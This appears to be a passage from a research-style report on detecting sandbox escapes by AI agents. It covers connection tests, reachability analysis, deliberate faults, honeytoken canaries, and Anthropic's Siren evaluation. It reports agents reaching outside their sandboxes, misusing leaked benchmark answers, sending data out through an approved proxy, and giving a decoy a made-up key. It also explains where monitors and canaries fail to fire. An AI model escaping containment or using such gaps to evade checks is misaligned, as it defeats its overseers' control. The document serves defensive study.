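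An overly strict limit can also go unnoticed in one case raised by the realism argument. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the result is reassuring, and an evaluator may conclude that the model can't carry out the attack when in fact it only lacked a tool. That error could go undetected for as long as an overly permissive limit.

Anthropic's new rules are a partial remedy because they call for evaluators to confirm before a run that each challenge is solvable in principle. If someone carries out a known solution inside the closed sandbox, using only the tools and hosts available to the agent, a missing tool will make the check fail. The check covers only the known solution, and an attacker with internet access might have found an easier one.

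## Testing the boundary and planting canaries

Since August, Anthropic's rules for cybersecurity evaluations have included pre-run escape checks, as Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* calls them. Several published methods make an open network produce a visible signal. They differ in what they detect and in how much an operator can conclude when no signal appears.

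| Method | What it detects | When the signal comes | What silence proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection test | An open route to the destination tried | When somebody runs the test, ideally before the agent starts | That route was closed at that moment, if the test itself worked |
| Reachability analysis | Any open route that the configuration permits | Before anything runs | The configuration has no such route, but the real network still might |
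| Deliberate fault | Controls that fail to notice an opening | Soon after staff create the opening | The controls missed it |
| Canary | An agent that reads or uses a planted item | During the run, once the agent has gone too far | Nobody touched that item |
| Report from the agent | A gap that the agent noticed | During the run | Very little |

### Why a failed connection proves little

*How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a guide from Aident AI, which sells tools for connecting agents to other services, includes a short script for testing internet access. The script runs inside the sandbox and uses the download program curl to request example.com, waiting up to five seconds. It prints `UNEXPECTED_PUBLIC_EGRESS` if the request succeeds and `EXPECTED_PUBLIC_BLOCK` otherwise.

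The test is fail-open because the script prints the reassuring message whenever curl fails, even if the sandbox is wide open. The command can fail because example.com is down, name lookups are broken, the reply is slow, or the sandbox doesn't have curl. The script also passes `--fail`, which makes curl treat an error page as a failure, so a forbidden site that returns "page not found" counts as blocked even though the connection went through.

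Repeating the request helps rule out only some of these causes. If example.com is down 1% of the time, it is unlikely to be down for two requests sent on different days. But if curl is missing, every request will fail.

Aident AI warns against accepting a single failed request as proof and recommends also trying a destination that the policy permits. As in Agent Sandbox's GitHub test, a success shows that the network is working. The forbidden destination could still be down, so it is worth requesting it from outside the sandbox as well:

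| Forbidden destination, from the sandbox | Permitted destination, from the sandbox | Forbidden destination, from outside | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The filter blocks this destination |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The sandbox's network or the test is broken |
| Fails | Succeeds | Fails | The destination is down |
| Succeeds | Either | Either | The route is open |

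A fully sealed sandbox has no permitted destination to try. The tester can instead briefly permit one test address, confirm that a request to it succeeds, remove the permission, and confirm that the same request now fails. Only the rule changed between the two requests, so it almost certainly explains the difference.

A connection can also appear to succeed when the route is closed. In one of Hawk's configurations, according to METR, the proxy accepts a connection before reaching the host, so a scan shows every port as open. A tester can avoid this false alarm by requesting a known piece of text and counting the route as open only if that text comes back.

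The test also has to use the same kind of program that the agent uses. On Hawk, a test program that ignores the proxy settings would be blocked from a forbidden host, but curl might still reach it.

### What to test, and how often

Testing one forbidden address is not enough. Aident AI notes that the default settings on Google's managed version of Agent Sandbox block private networks but permit the public internet. Someone who tried only a private address would see the expected block even though every public website was open.

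The guide recommends requesting a fixed IP address as well as a hostname, because a filter may treat the two differently. DNS lookups need their own test because a sandbox can block web requests but still send lookups to an outside server, which receives whatever names the agent asks for.

An approved proxy also needs its own test. If a package server will fetch any address it receives, allowing the sandbox to reach that server gives it access to the whole internet. The tester can check for this by requesting an unrelated website through the server and confirming that the server refuses.

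A proxy that blocks unrelated websites can still let data out. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic's red team found in May 2026. The proxy permitted connections to Anthropic's own service but did not check whose account a request used, so data could go to an outsider's account there. An ordinary connection test would have passed because the destination was supposed to be reachable. The fix was a proxy that also checks the type of data leaving and the credential sent with it.

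Aident AI advises repeating the tests after any change to the sandbox's software, proxy or network policy. Retesting would have caught the empty-allowlist bug in Claude Code if the user counted deleting the last domain as a change. Tests run only after changes would miss an opening that appears when nobody has changed anything.

Tests during the run can catch some of those. An hourly test finds a lasting opening after half an hour on average, but it has only about a 1-in-60 chance of catching one that lasts a minute. Catching brief openings at start-up, such as the one on Amazon's Kubernetes service, therefore requires a test that begins as soon as the sandbox does. The results should go to a log outside the sandbox, where the agent can't erase them.

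### Calculating which routes exist

Nobody can test every destination. IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, each with about 65,000 ports. Trying every combination at a million a second would take about nine years.

Automated reachability analysis avoids this by using the firewall rules, routes and network policies to calculate which machines can connect to which. It handles ranges of addresses and ports at once, so it can cover combinations that no tester would think to try. For example, an administrator who wants to let in replies from websites may write a rule that admits any traffic coming from port 80, the standard port for unencrypted web pages. Browsing works, but the rule also admits new connections that start from port 80. Few testers would try such a connection, but the calculation includes it.

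The program can also join links into longer routes. In Irregular's environment, it could have listed the route that Anthropic's research model took to the internet through a target machine, but only if somebody had set it to treat the targets as machines the agent might control. That assumption is reasonable in a hacking exercise, where the agent's job is to take over the targets.

The result is only as accurate as the description of the network. If the people setting up the analysis had entered the targets as offline, as everyone apparently believed they were, the program would have found no route to the internet. An analysis would also count a Kubernetes policy that nothing enforces as a working block. Firewall rules don't specify what a permitted server will do with a request, so an analysis based on them would have listed OpenAI's package server as an approved destination and missed its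 use as a message board.

Operators can use reachability analysis to choose which routes to test, then run a few connection tests from different machines to check whether the network description used in the analysis is right. If a test gets through on a route that the analysis showed as closed, the operator has an opening to fix and a reason not to trust the rest of the analysis yet.

### ChaoSlingr and deliberate faults

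Aaron Rinehart released ChaoSlingr while he was chief security architect at the healthcare company UnitedHealth Group. O'Reilly's *Engineer for the future of Cloud* (2019) describes it as one of the first open-source tools to apply chaos engineering to security. Chaos engineering means deliberately causing faults in a system to learn how it responds. In the ChaoSlingr experiment, staff made an unauthorised change to a network port and observed which security controls detected it.

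In normal operation, a lack of alerts could mean that nothing is wrong or that the monitor doesn't work. If staff open a port themselves and the monitor still raises no alert, they know it has failed.

An operator could do the same with an agent sandbox by permitting one forbidden address while no agent is running, then checking whether the connection test, the log review or an alert detects it. The operator should own the address, and the change should reverse itself automatically, because otherwise the experiment could leave a real misconfiguration in place.

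Deliberate faults can also help estimate how many accidental ones remain. Suppose staff create ten openings, and the usual checks find eight of them along with four that nobody planned. The checks seem to catch 80% of openings, which suggests there are about five accidental openings in total (4 ÷ 0.8), with one still undiscovered.

With only ten deliberate openings, however, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, which would put the total between four and nine. The estimate also assumes that accidental openings are as easy to find as deliberate ones. This is probably too optimistic, because staff can only create the kinds of fault they have thought of.

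### Canaries, from planted files to blocked prompts

A canary is a planted credential, file or address with no legitimate use, so any use of it raises an alert. The security researcher Lance Spitzner wrote about the idea in 2003 under the name "honeytokens", which is still common for planted data. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* lists a user account, a file and a link as the classic forms. More recently, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky designed honeytokens specifically to expose attackers that are AI models (*Cloak, Honey, Trap*).

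A traditional planted credential raises an alert when somebody tries to use it, because the defender monitors the service it appears to open. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) presents a version for AI agents that can act as soon as the agent reads the canary. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes*, explains how it works:

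1. The operator plants a random string somewhere the agent should never look, such as a directory outside the sandbox or a network service outside its task.
2. The agent gets out and reads the string.
3. The software running the agent includes what the agent read in its next request to the model.
4. A filter checks the request before it reaches the model, finds the string, and returns an error instead.

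The agent can't continue without its model, so the task visibly fails, as it does with the monitor Anthropic built after the July disclosures. If a helper agent reads the string, the error message repeats it, so passing the message on blocks the parent agent too.

However, an attacker who obtains the string could insert it into an organisation's prompts and block legitimate requests. The organisation would then have to replace the string to restore service.

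### How often canaries work

Anthropic measured the method with Siren, an evaluation that gives a model a task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside it. The researchers recorded an escape in 1,294 of 1,753 sessions. When they replayed those 1,294 sessions, they found that a canary would have blocked a request in 1,209 (93%). In 11 of the 1,209, according to Pogorelec, the model had seen the secret before making that request.

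The true detection rate could be lower, because the researchers counted an escape only when a tripwire outside the sandbox fired. (A tripwire is a rule that raises an alarm or stops a run when a forbidden event occurs.) An agent that got out without setting off the tripwire would not be among the 1,294. The researchers had also built the weaknesses themselves, so they had a good idea of where an agent would come out, whereas an operator who doesn't know about a gap has to guess where to put the canary.

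Thinkst, a company that sells canaries, reports an even higher rate in *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026). Its product is a decoy web service that offers to help any agent that finds it. Agents running on a range of models set it off 100% of the time on the company's test networks, but the post does not give the number of trials. Ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a true rate as low as 74%, and 100 out of 100 with a rate as low as about 97%. These agents were also attacking a network and so had a reason to explore it, unlike an agent that only has to install a package.

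The decoy service also asks agents questions about themselves. In one example, an agent gave an identifying key that turned out to be made up. Contact with the decoy is good evidence that an agent was there, but the agent's answers are much less reliable.

Neither Thinkst nor Pogorelec gives a false-alarm rate. An accidental match is very unlikely because eight random letters and digits allow about 218 trillion combinations. False alarms are more likely to come from legitimate activity, such as a maintenance agent that reads every file in a directory, including the planted one.

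Because escapes are rare, even a few false alarms would outnumber the real ones. Suppose an agent leaves its sandbox in one run out of 10,000, a canary catches 93% of these escapes, and one run in 1,000 causes a false alarm. Only about 8.5% of alerts would be real. If the false-alarm rate fell to one in 100,000, about 90% would be real. Planting canaries where no legitimate program looks therefore matters at least as much as a high detection rate.

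### What a silent canary proves

A canary raises no alert if the network is closed, or if the network is open but no agent touches the canary. Escapes are so rare that a thousand runs without an alert are almost as likely with an open network as with a closed one.

In *Honeypots for AI Agents*, obormot points out that canaries cover only the places where somebody has planted them, and that they detect access without preventing it. Anthropic's filter overcomes the second limitation by blocking the agent's next request. Coverage is still limited, because operators can plant files around their own machines but not across the public internet. A canary beside Irregular's test machines would not have been triggered when an agent went straight from its container to a real company's website.

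For leaked test answers, it may be better to put the canary in the answers themselves. If the benchmark's publisher had included a unique string in each solution file, and Frontier had blocked any request containing one, Kimi K3's run would have stopped as soon as the model read the solution. The string would catch an agent however it got the file, even from its own disk. This works only for files the publisher controls, not for a discussion of the answers on somebody else's website.

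obormot suggests another use for the alerts. They show which files and credentials agents reach for in practice, including agents that are doing legitimate work, and the operator can use this to decide where the limits should be.

### Siren: can agents be led to report a gap?

A report from the agent would be better than a canary alert, because the agent could describe the gap without going through it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on whether agents can be led to do this. It describes results for Claude models and tests several ways to keep them inside the sandbox, including a tool for reporting weaknesses in it.

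The evaluation has more than 1,700 scenarios built on 26 sandbox environments. Anthropic ran six models without the safeguards that come with its products. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, and 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, give the main results:

| Condition | How often models reached outside |
|---|---|
| No mitigations, newer models | 21–32% of scenarios |
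| Prompt describes the sandbox and its rules | 68–96% less often; about 2% of scenarios or fewer for newer models |
| Reporting tool | 7–33 percentage points lower |
| Rules, reporting tool and auto mode together | 0–3.7% of scenarios |

The newer models are the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2. Their rates without mitigations are far below the 74% of sessions with a recorded escape in the canary replay, so the replay probably used a different model or set-up. The 33-point drop must come from an older model, since none of the newer ones started above 32%.

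Reaching outside did not always lead to misuse. Siren separately counts "misaligned use", which means using outside material in a way no reasonable reading of the task allows. The newer models did this in 0.6–1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. With all three mitigations, the rate was zero for five of the six models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

The reporting tool changed what the models did. Faisal describes it as an alternative to both exploiting a weakness and abandoning the task. This fits Anthropic's finding that the research model reliably stopped once its instructions included a legitimate way to give up.

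But these figures measure how often models stayed inside the sandbox, not how often they reported the gap. A model that stayed inside may have noticed the gap and said nothing, or never noticed it. To measure reporting directly, researchers would need to count accurate reports in weakened sandboxes and false reports in sound ones. False reports matter because operators will stop reading reports that are usually wrong.

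The rules in the prompt have a similar limitation. One of them tells the model to stop and report it if the task needs something it hasn't received. An agent that follows this rule may report only that a file is missing. Someone then supplies the file, the task succeeds and the gap in the sandbox remains.

Asking agents to look harder could also backfire. Some of Siren's prompts told the model to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, or gave it broad authority over its machine. Removing this text reduced reaching outside by 23–26 points in five of the six models, whereas removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed it by at most six points. An operator who wants reports should probably ask the agent to mention any gaps it comes across rather than search for them.

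Cross reports that auto mode, which checks actions before they run, stopped the first command that read or fetched the restricted material in 96–100% of replayed misuse cases. It did much worse in replays of the July incidents, but those replays used a different measure, and auto mode had instructions to allow intended hacking in them. A blocked command also leaves a record that somebody can investigate.

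According to 杨, Anthropic cautions that Siren's rates do not measure how often escapes happen in real use, and that the mitigations do not replace a correctly configured sandbox. The mitigations can also make a misconfiguration harder to notice. An agent that follows its rules and stays inside the sandbox never touches a canary, so when agents behave well, an untouched canary is weaker evidence that the sandbox is configured correctly. Any gap would still be open to a later agent without such rules.

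The reporting tool could make up for this if agents use it. If Gemini had filed a report when it stopped in May, Google and Irregular would have had a reason to check the network about two months before Anthropic found the fault.
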